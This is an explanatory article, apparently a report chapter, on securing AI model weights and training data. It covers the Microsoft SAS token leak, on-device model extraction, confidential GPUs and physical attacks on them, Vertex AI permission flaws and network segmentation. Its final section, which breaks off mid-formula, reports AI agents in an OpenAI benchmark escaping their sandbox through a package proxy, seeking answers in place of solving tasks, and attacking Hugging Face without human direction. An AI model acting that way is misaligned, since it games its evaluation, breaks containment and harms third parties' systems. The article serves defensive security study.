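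The token was hard to spot from inside Azure. A user's browser creates this type of token by signing it with the account's master key, and Azure does not record the event. According to Wiz, administrators therefore have no list of the tokens in circulation, and a storage account can look completely private while a public link gives access to all of it. Administrators can log token use, but they must turn on logging for each account and pay for it. Even then, a token does not appear in the logs until someone uses it. Neither company said whether logging was on for this account, or whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link to reach the private files.

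Microsoft scans its public repositories for leaked credentials and acknowledged that its scanner had found this link. The system wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Microsoft says it has since fixed the cause and now looks for any token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about how much Azure was to blame. Microsoft said there was no security flaw in Azure Storage or in the token feature, and that a researcher had included the token by mistake. Wiz argued that this type of token is unsafe for sharing files outside an organisation, because it can last indefinitely and nobody can keep track of it. Both accounts fit the facts, but Wiz has the stronger argument about prevention. People will sometimes choose the wrong settings, and here that mistake produced a token that was valid for thirty years, with no record that it existed. Trend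 Micro reported another over-permissive token at Microsoft, which affected releases of Microsoft's PC Manager software.

### Why encryption made no difference

Neither Wiz nor Microsoft mentioned encryption in describing the incident. But Microsoft's *Determine Azure Storage encryption* states that Azure encrypts all storage accounts with 256-bit AES, that customers cannot turn this off, and that Azure decrypts the data automatically before a user retrieves it.

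A request carrying the leaked token would have passed the permission check in step 4 above. The key service would then have unlocked the data key as usual, and the storage service would have sent out readable files. If the example model had been in that account, anyone with the link could have downloaded all 2 TB of it, ready to run. Neither a longer encryption key nor a key-encryption key controlled by the researchers would have prevented this.

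The token's write permission would also have defeated the authentication tags. If an attacker had used it to replace a file, Azure would have encrypted the replacement and computed a valid tag for it. The tags reveal only changes that someone makes directly to the disk, bypassing the storage service.

Wiz considered this a serious risk because the shared models were in a format that can run code when loaded. An attacker could have planted malicious code in the models and waited for other researchers to download them. Wiz reported no sign that this had happened.

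### What would have prevented the exposure

The simplest remedy would have been to keep the published models in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends. Even a token configured just as badly would then have opened no private files. This depends on somebody knowing what each account contains. Neither company explained why backups of employees' computers were in the same account as models for the public. With an inventory of copies, Microsoft might have noticed the backups there before Wiz did.

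Shorter-lived credentials would also have reduced the exposure. Microsoft recommends that SAS tokens last no more than an hour, but this one was valid for about 30 years. Azure also offers a token that expires within seven days and records which user created it. A download link in a public repository has to work for much longer than that, so short-lived tokens would not have suited this use.

Short-lived tokens suit private weights better, because an inference server can request new ones automatically. But at the speed of Meta's LLaMA link, a thief could still download roughly two-fifths of the example model in an hour.

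Client-side encryption protects weights even when a storage credential leaks. Suppose the developer encrypts the 2 TB of weights before uploading them, stores the encrypted data key with the file and keeps the key-encryption key in a separate key service. Someone who finds a link to the storage account then gets only the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key. To read the weights, they also need permission to use the key service, which the developer can limit to a few inference servers. An attacker with write access could still delete the file, but any change to it would fail the tag check.

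Client-side encryption works only if the storage credential does not also give access to the decryption key. The storage account that Wiz found held backups containing passwords and secret keys. If one of those had been a login for the key service, a single leaked link might have exposed both the encrypted files and the key to decrypt them. Client-side encryption also leaves the weights readable in the memory of the servers that run the model.

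Destroying encryption keys would have been a good way to dispose of the backups. Microsoft described them as belonging to former employees, so it may have had little reason to keep them. If each backup had its own key, Microsoft could have destroyed that key when the employee left, making every encrypted copy of the backup unreadable. A single key for the whole account would not have worked, because destroying it would also have made the published models unavailable.

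### Encrypting training data

Training data needs much the same protection, and in May 2025 security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on it. The US agencies included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists the intended readers as defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice is therefore mainly for organisations that use AI, although much of it applies to developers too.

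*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and other agencies, recommends sorting data by sensitivity, restricting access accordingly and encrypting the data in storage, in transit and during processing. It describes AES-256 as the de facto industry standard and as resistant to quantum computers. It also recommends using storage devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for encryption modules, and processing data in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer. Before an organisation reuses or discards a drive, it should erase the data securely, for instance by destroying the encryption key.

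The agencies spend much more time on tampering than on theft. The three risks they examine in detail are unreliable data from suppliers, malicious changes to data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually comes to differ from its training data. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can tamper with them by buying expired domains on the list and putting new pictures there. The NSA and its partners report that an effective attack on one such dataset, COYO-700M, could cost as little as $60. Encryption at rest does not help against this, because the data is already bad when the developer encrypts it.

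For data already in storage, the agencies recommend cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and a signature proves who approved a version. Each person who revises the data should sign the revision. Checking these signatures would reveal the kind of tampering that the Microsoft token allowed, if the signing keys were not in the storage account. Azure would accept and encrypt an attacker's altered file, but the attacker could not produce a valid signature for it.

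Training data is harder to keep secret than weights because more people and programs have to read it. RAND's restricted interfaces can keep staff from reading finished weights, but training data goes through many jobs before training. Programs remove duplicates, filter out poor or suspicious material and convert the rest into tokens, while people inspect samples to check that the programs worked. Each job needs readable data and therefore permission to use a decryption key. An intruder who takes over any one of them can read whatever data that job can read.

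Security checks increase the number of people and programs that read training data. The NSA and its partners advise developers to check the data for anomalies before training, clean it before every training or fine-tuning run, and audit it regularly. They also advise saving each lasting change as a new entry, which helps to trace tampering but leaves more copies to protect. Researchers also share datasets with colleagues and outsiders, and Wiz describes oversharing as one of the risks behind the Microsoft exposure.

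A developer can limit the damage by dividing the data and encrypting each part with a different key. Microsoft describes a design in which a separate program hands out data keys, so each job can get only the keys for the part it needs. A job that cleans licensed books could not then read customers' conversations. Removing duplicates is harder to restrict this way because a program has to compare documents across the whole collection, though it may be able to compare hashes instead of the full text.

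It makes sense to reserve the strictest controls for data whose exposure would do serious harm, since much of the rest is already public. The agencies also suggest replacing sensitive details with realistic but false ones before training, so that training jobs never handle the real ones. This also keeps the real details out of the model's outputs. The NSA and its partners warn that attackers can analyse those outputs to recover details of the training data, which encrypting the original files does not prevent.

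## Phone apps and Nvidia's confidential GPUs: protecting weights while they run

A computer normally has to decrypt a model before running it, because methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are slow. Even with client-side encryption, the weights therefore become readable in the memory of the machine that runs the model, and someone who controls that machine can look for them there. The problem is clearest on phones, where the user controls the machine and may also be the thief.

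### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps contain small models that recognise faces, read bank cards or sort messages. Because the models run on the phone, they work offline and keep photos private, but every user also gets a copy of the model file.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, studied how well developers protected those copies. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Their software unpacked each app, searched for model files and tested whether the files looked encrypted. Encryption spreads a file's bytes almost evenly over the 256 possible values, so the researchers measured the evenness, or entropy:

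$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of the file's bytes with the value $b$. Entropy reaches its maximum of 8 when every value is equally common. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. They excluded compressed files, which also score high.

Of the 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models, so anyone could get the models by downloading and unpacking the app. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

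The researchers then picked 82 of the apps that seemed to use encryption and tried to recover decrypted models from the phone's memory. They could get the model to run in only 29 of them, partly because some apps would not install and others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper reports 66%). This rate is not a reliable estimate for all encrypted apps, because the researchers chose the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models. They also deliberately used simple tools, so a more skilled attacker might have recovered more.

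App developers often buy models from the same few suppliers, so one theft can affect many apps. The 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps. Face++, one of the suppliers, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

Sun and colleagues found decrypted models in a lending app's memory even though the app had encrypted each model, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle. In 12 of the 15 cases they list, the app released the memory with the readable model still in it. Erasing the model promptly would have given a thief less time to copy it, although a model has to be readable while it runs.

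The researchers contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect the models, and one was waiting for better hardware.

### What has changed since 2020

Later studies suggest that attackers can still access most on-device models. *DEMISTIFY*, a tool presented in April 2024, finds the model inside an app and generates scripts to reuse it. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%.

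In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted models for a more benign purpose, to let app stores add watermarks to them. A watermarked model gives prearranged answers to secret test inputs, so its owner can identify a stolen copy by querying it. The tool has to take the model out of the app, change its weights and put it back, and it succeeded for 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%).

These success rates cover encrypted and unencrypted models together, so they do not show whether encryption has improved since 2020. In a pilot test by the THEMIS researchers, the 2020 extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Encryption can delay a thief even when it cannot keep the model secret. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences on phones, still calls model theft "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption methods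 and file formats.

Apple's own software also contains many readable models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante et al., 2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems and classed 368 as having unencrypted weights. That count includes copies of the same model on different devices. It also depends partly on a weak test, which 43 of the 281 weight files passed only because their sampled values were all identical. Those 43 files made up more than half of the data. A stricter test left 238 files, totalling 177 MiB. Apple may not consider some of these weights, such as those of a spam filter, worth hiding.

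Readable weights may also be open to tampering. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in one model's weights on a virtual iPhone whose software restrictions they had removed, and this altered the model's answers to seven of eight test inputs. Apple's devices check a cryptographic seal on their system files at start-up, but the researchers saw no further check when the phone used the model.

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 studies and found that about half of the proposed defences addressed intellectual property theft. One defence is to run the model in a part of the processor that the phone's ordinary software cannot read. *TZ-LLM* (2025) does this for language models using TrustZone, a protected area on Arm processors.

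Protected areas on phones have usually worked poorly with fast AI hardware. In the 2020 study, 54% of the apps with models used the phone's graphics chip, which programs inside the protected area could not easily or efficiently use. Some designs keep part of the model inside the protected area and send disguised weights to the faster chip. The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues describes an attack that broke such a disguise by comparing the weights with those of a public model. This kind of disguise therefore gives less protection to a developer that fine-tunes a public model than to one that trains its own.

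### How confidential computing works on Nvidia's GPUs

A developer that runs its model in a data centre can keep the machine out of its customers' hands, but it often rents that machine from a cloud provider. The provider's hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. A dishonest administrator or an intruder who took over the hypervisor could use it to copy the weights.

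Confidential computing is meant to keep such people out. Nvidia offers it on several generations of its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, including Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. A GPU takes its instructions from a general-purpose processor (CPU), so the protected environment has to include both chips. Loading an encrypted model works roughly like this:

1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but cannot read its memory.
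2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a session key. They use it to encrypt the data and instructions that pass between them, and the GPU blocks outside access to its own memory.
3. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed statement of the firmware, software and settings in use. Producing and checking these statements is called attestation.
4. The virtual machine sends the statements to the developer's key service, which checks the signatures and compares the contents with a list of approved versions.
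5. If everything matches, the key service sends the data key for the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them, checks their tags and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

This is the envelope encryption from the Microsoft case, except that getting the data key now requires both a valid login and proof of what the machine is running.

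In simplified form, the CPU's statement is a signature over three things:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{s}(m \,\|\, n \,\|\, k)$$

The measurement $m$ is a set of hashes of the virtual machine's software and settings. The key service generates a new random number $n$ for each request, so an attacker cannot reuse an old statement. The virtual machine creates the public key $k$ and keeps the matching private key in its protected memory. The key service uses $k$ to encrypt the data key. If an attacker replaced $k$ with their own key, the signature would no longer match. The signing key $s$ belongs to the hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate showing it is genuine.

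Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe a design of this kind for AI services in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), meant to protect customers' prompts as well as the developer's weights.

With confidential computing, an intruder who controls only the hypervisor sees encrypted memory, but one who exploits a flaw in the inference software inside the virtual machine can still read the weights.

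Attestation proves which code is running but doesn't show whether that code is safe. If the developer approves a version with a debugging tool that copies memory, the key service will release the key to it. Anyone who can add a version to the approved list can therefore get the weights, so RAND's rule of approval by several people is as important here as it is for copying the file. The developer also has to remove old versions with known flaws from the list, or an intruder could start one and receive the key.

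Even a careful review of each function may miss a way to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current systems have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining individually harmless operations into one that leaks data.

### What it costs and where the protection ends

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says confidential computing adds about 10–20% to latency (waiting time), a figure taken from a 2024 study of the Hopper H100 GPU and a 2025 study of both CPUs and GPUs. It also claims that most models run without confidential computing because of this delay, but cites no survey of what developers do.

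A developer cannot tell from a latency figure how many extra GPUs it would need to serve the same number of customers. That number also depends on how much data crosses the encrypted links. The weights cross from the CPU to the GPU once, when the model starts, and then stay in GPU memory for millions of requests. Prompts and answers are tiny by comparison. But a large model spread over many GPUs also passes intermediate results between them, so measurements on small models may not apply to it.

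The example model would need at least 25 H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, just to hold its weights. Those GPUs would fill more than three standard servers of eight. The weights would have different protection in different places:

| Where the weights are | What protects them | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encryption with a data key | Nothing readable without the key |
| Virtual machine's memory | Encryption by the CPU | Readable weights, to software inside the virtual machine |
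| Link between CPU and GPU | Encryption with a session key | The timing and amount of traffic |
| GPU memory | A block on outside access | Readable weights, to anyone who gets past the block |
| Links between GPUs in one protected group | Encryption | The timing and amount of traffic |
| Network between racks | Nothing from confidential computing | Any weights sent, unless the developer encrypts them separately |

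According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia can protect at most one rack of GPUs together, in its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system. A developer that uses several racks has to secure the connections between them in some other way. One machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for the whole group.

GPU memory is the most important gap. The GPU reads the weights every time it processes a request, and Jain and colleagues say that encrypting its memory would slow it down too much. The weights are therefore held there unencrypted, behind an access control. Someone who can probe the hardware, or bypass the access control through the GPU's firmware, may be able to read them.

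The protection also depends on chips that Nvidia does not make. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and its checks on code rely on the CPU's protected environment. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose weights even if the GPU works as Nvidia intended. They add that commercial threat models, which list the attacks manufacturers commit to resisting, leave out physical attacks.

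### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that showed how much that exclusion matters. Each required physical access to the server's memory. The equipment cost about $50 for the cheapest attack, Battering RAM, and less than $1,000 for each of the other two.

Battering RAM defeated AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs, on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap recovered the key that an Intel server uses to sign SGX attestations. TEE.fail recovered secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from newer DDR5 servers protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. It also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing by making an unprotected AI workload look protected. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside their threat models.

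A stolen attestation key may do more damage than the theft of whatever one server has in memory. In the formula above, someone who has $s$ can sign any measurement $m$ together with their own public key $k$. A key service that accepted the signature would then send the data key for the weights to an ordinary computer. If the service accepted any genuine Intel machine, the attacker might not need to enter the developer's data centre. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use that key to request the data key.

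A developer can make this harder by keeping a list of its own machines and having the key service refuse all others. The attacker would then need physical access to a listed machine, so security would again depend on guards, locked racks and the honesty of data-centre staff. Renting from a trustworthy provider with good guards still exposes the model much less than putting it on a customer's phone. But a developer that adopted confidential computing because it did not trust the provider would get little protection against the people who maintain the servers.

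### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make some of these thefts harder without new hardware. They assume that the attacker can copy the contents of GPU memory or watch the link between CPU and GPU, but has not taken over the server's software. Inference software normally puts a model's layers in GPU memory in order and in large unbroken stretches, so an attacker who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins and reassemble the model.

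CloakLM disrupts that order by loading the layers in a random sequence, moving pieces of them to scattered places in GPU memory, and filling the link's spare capacity with meaningless traffic. The server keeps a map of where everything is, so the model gives the same answers as before.

The researchers tested CloakLM on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. For the smallest, Llama 3.1, it cut the share of the layout that was contiguous in physical memory from 91% to 2%. They then acted as an attacker who had a copy of GPU memory, knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to test guesses against. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 GB of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it. CloakLM scatters memory in pieces of 2 MB, so 64 MB makes 32 pieces, which can be arranged in $32!$ ways, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$.

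They also tested an attack that reconstructs a model by watching the link. They simulated the monitoring equipment in software and used a small image classifier in place of a language model. Shuffling the layers cut the reconstructed classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two possible answers.

Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in normal operation. They could rearrange the memory about once every 1,000 to 1,500 processing steps with negligible effect, though each rearrangement took around 1.5 seconds per GPU. Start-up took 9 seconds longer for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds longer for the 30-billion-parameter one, mainly because of the extra traffic. At the same rate, the example model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, although loading several GPUs in parallel might reduce that.

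The extra traffic also slows a thief who copies GPU memory over the link. Copying 48 GB took more than eight minutes, up from 45 seconds. At that speed, copying the example model's 2 TB over a single link would take about six hours. But a large model is spread over many GPUs, and an attacker who could read 25 of them at once would need about 15 minutes.

CloakLM does not encrypt anything, so the weights in each 2 MB piece are still readable. The number of possible arrangements protects the model only if the attacker has to guess blindly. An attacker who could tell from the numbers in a piece where it belonged would have far fewer arrangements to try, and a public model from the same family might help, as it did in the attack on disguised phone weights. The two attacks that Jain and colleagues tested relied on the normal memory layout, and neither used this kind of comparison.

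Anyone who takes over the server's operating system or can read the map can undo the scattering completely. The researchers exclude such attackers and recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing. They accept that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover some data, and aim to make reconstructing the model cost more than training an equivalent one. Their tests do not show that they achieve this for a model as large as the example, which might cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

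## The Vertex AI flaws: separating models inside a shared cloud

Confidential computing protects weights from whoever runs the machine, but not from the developer's other software. A training job or a second model may have permission to read the same files, and an intruder who takes it over gets that permission too. *ModeLeak*, a November 2024 report from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes flaws of this kind in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and running models. A single training job could read all the data in a customer's project, and an uploaded model could copy the other models.

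### Zones and default-deny rules

Most systems at an AI developer, including computers used for email and programs that clean training data, never need the weights. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* therefore tells developers to isolate sensitive infrastructure on separate network segments, including in cloud training environments. A natural division has five zones: office machines, data preparation, training, weight storage and inference.

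A default-deny firewall between two zones blocks every connection except those on an allowed list. Each rule names a source, a destination and a purpose, such as letting inference servers request files from weight storage. If someone adds a machine and forgets about it, a default-deny network leaves it cut off, while a permissive network, which blocks only listed connections, leaves it open to every other machine.

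Network segmentation is meant to limit lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) recommends dividing networks much more finely than organisations traditionally have, with controls on individual machines, applications and databases. The US government already requires its civilian agencies to isolate their systems so that an intruder in one application cannot easily reach the rest.

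Cloud customers can also use separate accounts, which Google calls projects. Each project has its own files, machines and permissions, so a permission that covers everything in one project does not apply in another. A private endpoint also limits connections to machines on the customer's own network.

An error in September 2025 showed one advantage of such endpoints. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), Vertex AI sent some responses to the wrong recipients because internal proxies mishandled one type of request and returned the answer to one request as the answer to the next. The error affected Claude and other third-party models, but not Google's own. Customers who had deployed a model themselves were affected only if they used a shared public endpoint. The bulletin does not mention any exposure of model weights.

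### Why a job's identity is a boundary too

A developer with its own data centre can put a firewall between the training machines and the disks that hold the weights. In a cloud, the files sit behind a storage service that many machines can contact, and which mainly checks the requester's credentials before releasing a file. Microsoft's exposed link worked from anywhere because the storage service required only the token in the link.

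Requests for access often come from programs. A training job that a researcher starts on Vertex AI runs under its own account, called a service account. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* (Agent Platform is the newer name for Vertex AI) explains that the job can access whatever this account can access, regardless of the researcher's own permissions. If the customer doesn't choose an account, the platform uses a default one called a service agent. Its permissions can include reading every stored file in the project and all the data in BigQuery, Google's database service.

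What a person $u$ can reach is therefore more than their own account allows:

$$R(u) = P(u) \cup \bigcup_{j \in J(u)} P(j)$$

$P(u)$ is the set of permissions on the person's own account. $J(u)$ is the set of identities whose jobs the person can start or take over, and $P(j)$ is the set of permissions each identity $j$ in $J(u)$ has. An administrator who checks only $P(u)$ may conclude that the person can do almost nothing. Security engineers call a program that misuses its greater permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them a "confused deputy".

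Under zero trust, a machine gets no permissions just for being on the internal network. CISA tells designers to assume intruders are already inside and to treat every connection as potentially malicious until it is verified. When a training job requests a file, the system checks which job it is, which machine it is running on and whether it is allowed to have that file. CISA also wants these checks to continue while the connection is open, so a job loses access when it no longer needs it.

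### The flaws of 2024

To exploit the training-job flaw, an attacker needed permission to create a custom training job. Such a job runs code that the customer supplies, so Unit 42's researchers could make it do whatever its identity allowed. The default identity was the Custom Code Service Agent. Even if a job needed only one dataset, this identity let it create, read, change and delete any storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project and access every BigQuery table.

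The researchers also used the job to download restricted software from Google's internal repositories, but could not tell how serious that was. RAND's advice to limit who may start a training job seems more important given these flaws, because anyone who could start one on Vertex AI could effectively access everything in the project.

Customers can upload a model together with the software that runs it, so a model from a public website may come with hostile code. Unit 42 demonstrated the model-theft flaw by deploying a malicious model in a test project. The model ran under an identity that could not create, change or delete anything, but could read the files of every model deployed in the project, including other teams' models.

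The malicious model could also read the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces, usually much smaller than the model it modifies. Vertex AI had disabled the export button for these language models, but the malicious model could copy their adapters directly from storage. Unit 42 did not report reaching the weights of the base models.

Read-only access is enough to steal model weights. Encryption at rest would not have helped with either flaw, for the same reason as in the Microsoft case.

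Unit 42 and SC Media reported that Google had fixed both flaws but did not explain how, and Google does not seem to have published an account of the fixes. Google Cloud has said that its in-house researchers separately found and fixed previously unknown flaws in Vertex AI, and that it changed parts of the platform's architecture to make it more secure. Unit 42 advised customers to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, and to keep test environments separate from production.

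### A five-zone layout for the example model

Suppose a developer keeps a finished 2 TB model, ten training snapshots totaling 20 TB, and 10 TB of training data in one project with a flat network, meaning one with no internal barriers. A researcher uses the same project for an experiment that needs only 10 GB of that data. The experiment loads a software package in which an attacker has hidden malicious code. If the job's identity has permissions as broad as those Unit 42 found, the attacker can read and delete all 32 TB.

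The developer could instead give each zone its own project and network:

| Zone | What it holds | Connections it may start |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Staff computers | To data preparation and training, to submit jobs and read their logs |
| Data preparation | 10 TB of training data | To listed outside sources, to collect data |
| Training | Running jobs | To data preparation, to read a job's dataset; to weight storage, to save and reload that job's snapshots |
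| Weight storage | The 2 TB model and 20 TB of snapshots | None |
| Inference | Running copies of the finished model | To weight storage, to read the finished model |

Five zones could have 20 one-way connections between them, but this layout allows only five. Customers' requests enter the inference zone through a gateway, and only data preparation can open outside connections. Nobody in the office can reach the weight files directly. The inference servers can read a snapshot only after two people approve it for release.

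Each training job also gets its own identity, which can read one dataset and use one folder for snapshots. The same malicious package would then give the attacker much less:

| What the compromised experiment could reach | Flat project, broad identity | Five zones, one identity per job |
|---|---|---|
| Its own 10 GB of data | Read, change or delete | Read |
| Its own snapshots | Read, change or delete | Read or change |
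| The rest of the training data | Read, change or delete | Nothing |
| The example model and its snapshots | Read, change or delete | Nothing |
| The internet | Open, unless someone has blocked it | Blocked |

The zones alone would not achieve this. Jobs in the training zone need to contact weight storage to save their snapshots, so the firewall would let the experiment's request for the 2 TB model through. The storage service would refuse it because of the job's narrow identity. Narrow identities alone would not be enough either, because on a flat network the attacker could still send the experiment's own data to the internet and attack neighbouring machines. Both of Unit 42's tests relied on the compromised machine connecting out to the researchers.

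Keeping the weights in a separate project helps even if a researcher forgets to choose an identity with narrow permissions, because the default service agent gets its permissions on the project where the job runs.

The layout cannot protect the example model from the job that trains it, because the job must hold all the weights in the cluster's memory. An attacker who compromised the job would still need to get 2 TB out of the training zone, which has no internet connection. The attacker could try to hide data in the logs that researchers read in the office.

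Permitted traffic can carry stolen data in less obvious ways. In December 2024, Google Cloud disclosed a flaw in how Vertex AI worked with VPC Service Controls, a feature that draws a perimeter around a customer's cloud services. A request to Gemini, Google's own model, could include the web address of a media file, and an attacker inside the perimeter could get sensitive data out by encoding it in that address. Google fixed this by rejecting such addresses when the perimeter is on. A developer can avoid more of these routes by disconnecting weight storage from outside networks altogether, as RAND proposes for SL5.

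### Later flaws on the same platform

More than a year after *ModeLeak*, other researchers obtained the permissions of the same Custom Code Service Agent. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a report for the security company XM Cyber, describes how a user whose role was supposed to allow only viewing could take control of the main machine in a cluster running Ray, a program that spreads work over many computers. That machine ran under the Custom Code Service Agent, so the user could read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data, but limits on the stolen credential stopped the user from managing other accounts.

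Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended", but it also passed their report to the product team to decide whether to change anything. Google's answer is hard to accept, because a customer who gives someone a role called Viewer has no reason to expect that person to be able to change files.

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, found a similar problem with AI agents, programs in which a model can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent deployed on Vertex AI ran under a default identity that could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google revised its documentation to explain which identities the platform uses, though customers who don't read it will presumably keep the default. Google also recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs (The Hacker News, 2026).

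The agent's identity could also download some of Google's restricted software images, which are used to build the platform's services. Google confirmed that other controls prevent this identity from altering production images. An intruder could therefore study Google's software but could not use this route to plant code in other customers' systems.

A flaw in Google's upload software let an outsider cross the boundary between customers. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) examined the library that developers use to send models to Vertex AI. If a customer didn't specify a temporary storage location, the library chose one with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker in another organisation could claim that location, receive the upload and swap the model for a malicious one. The attacker needed no access to the customer's project, only its ID, which is often public.

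Once the customer deployed the swapped model, the attacker's code ran under the same type of prediction identity that Unit 42 had used in 2024. In Unit 42's test environment, this identity could still read files from other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 5 March. On 31 March Google added a random part to the names, and on 15 April it added an ownership check. Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code* (2026) covered the flaw in June. Customers are protected only if they install the corrected version of the library.

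Those fixes closed the attacker's way in, but Unit 42 does not say that Google reduced what the prediction identity can read. Isolation between models in the same project therefore seems to have improved little between 2024 and 2026. The evidence on isolation between customers is mixed, because an outsider could breach it through the upload library, but Google fixed the flaw within six weeks of the report.

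These reports cover only Google's cloud platform, so they don't show whether Amazon's or Microsoft's is better, and none of them describes a real theft. Unit 42 and XM Cyber belong to companies that sell cloud security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But Google accepted most of the technical findings and changed its software or its documentation in response.

### What separation costs

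Narrow identities take work to set up, and Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service. A lab that wanted a separate identity for each of 100 experiments in one region would need at least five projects. Some jobs also keep the default identity whatever the customer chooses. In batch inference, which runs a model over a large set of stored inputs, the platform still uses its own service agent to read and write the data.

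Researchers would feel the delays most. In the five-zone layout, they have to wait for a colleague to review the request and change a rule before they can try another dataset or install a package from the internet, which they can do at once in the flat project. Published measurements of how much this slows research are hard to find, but the inconvenience creates steady pressure to make exceptions.

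Exceptions pile up because the people who request them rarely have a reason to get them removed. A developer that grants two a week and removes none has 104 extra rules after a year, on top of the five it designed. Each may have been sensible at the time. But an exception meant to let a training job contact the internet for an afternoon can cancel much of the layout's benefit if it stays in place for a year.

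Segmentation rules also become outdated when the systems around them change. CISA notes that people write and manage traditional segmentation rules by hand, often for particular network addresses. If a machine is removed and another is given its address, the new machine is allowed the same connections. Rules tied to a job's identity avoid this problem, but the identity may keep its permissions after the experiment ends. CISA says organisations have to keep re-evaluating their controls for as long as they use them.

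A developer can give every exception an owner and an expiry date, and delete rules that no traffic has used for months. It has to be careful with deletions, because a connection for restoring backups may go unused for years and then be needed urgently.

The developer can save some of this effort by applying the strictest rules to weight storage, where work changes least. Only two of the five connections lead there, and a new experiment needs only a new identity and folder. Data preparation changes far more often, as researchers add sources and tools. Looser rules for data preparation would put the 10 TB of training data in that zone at greater risk, but they would not open a path to the weights.

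## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: a boundary that failed and the records that remained

Any service that machines in an isolated network can still use can give them a way out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet through the one service OpenAI let them contact. They then spent a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face published accounts of the intrusion in July, and OpenAI published a technical report with a timestamped record on 26 August.

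The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and attacked it without human direction.

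Each agent ran its commands in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The model runs on other machines, so its weights do not have to be in the sandbox.

### The package proxy

Agents writing software often need packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers publish online. The sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but OpenAI let them get packages through Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory was connected to the internet and worked as a proxy, fetching a package from a public site when a sandbox asked for it and keeping a copy for later requests.

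Agents found flaws that let them make Artifactory send requests to addresses they chose. This is the network version of the "confused deputy" problem on Vertex AI. The places a sandbox $s$ can effectively reach are:

$$E(s) = D(s) \cup \bigcup_{p \in X(s)} D(p)$$

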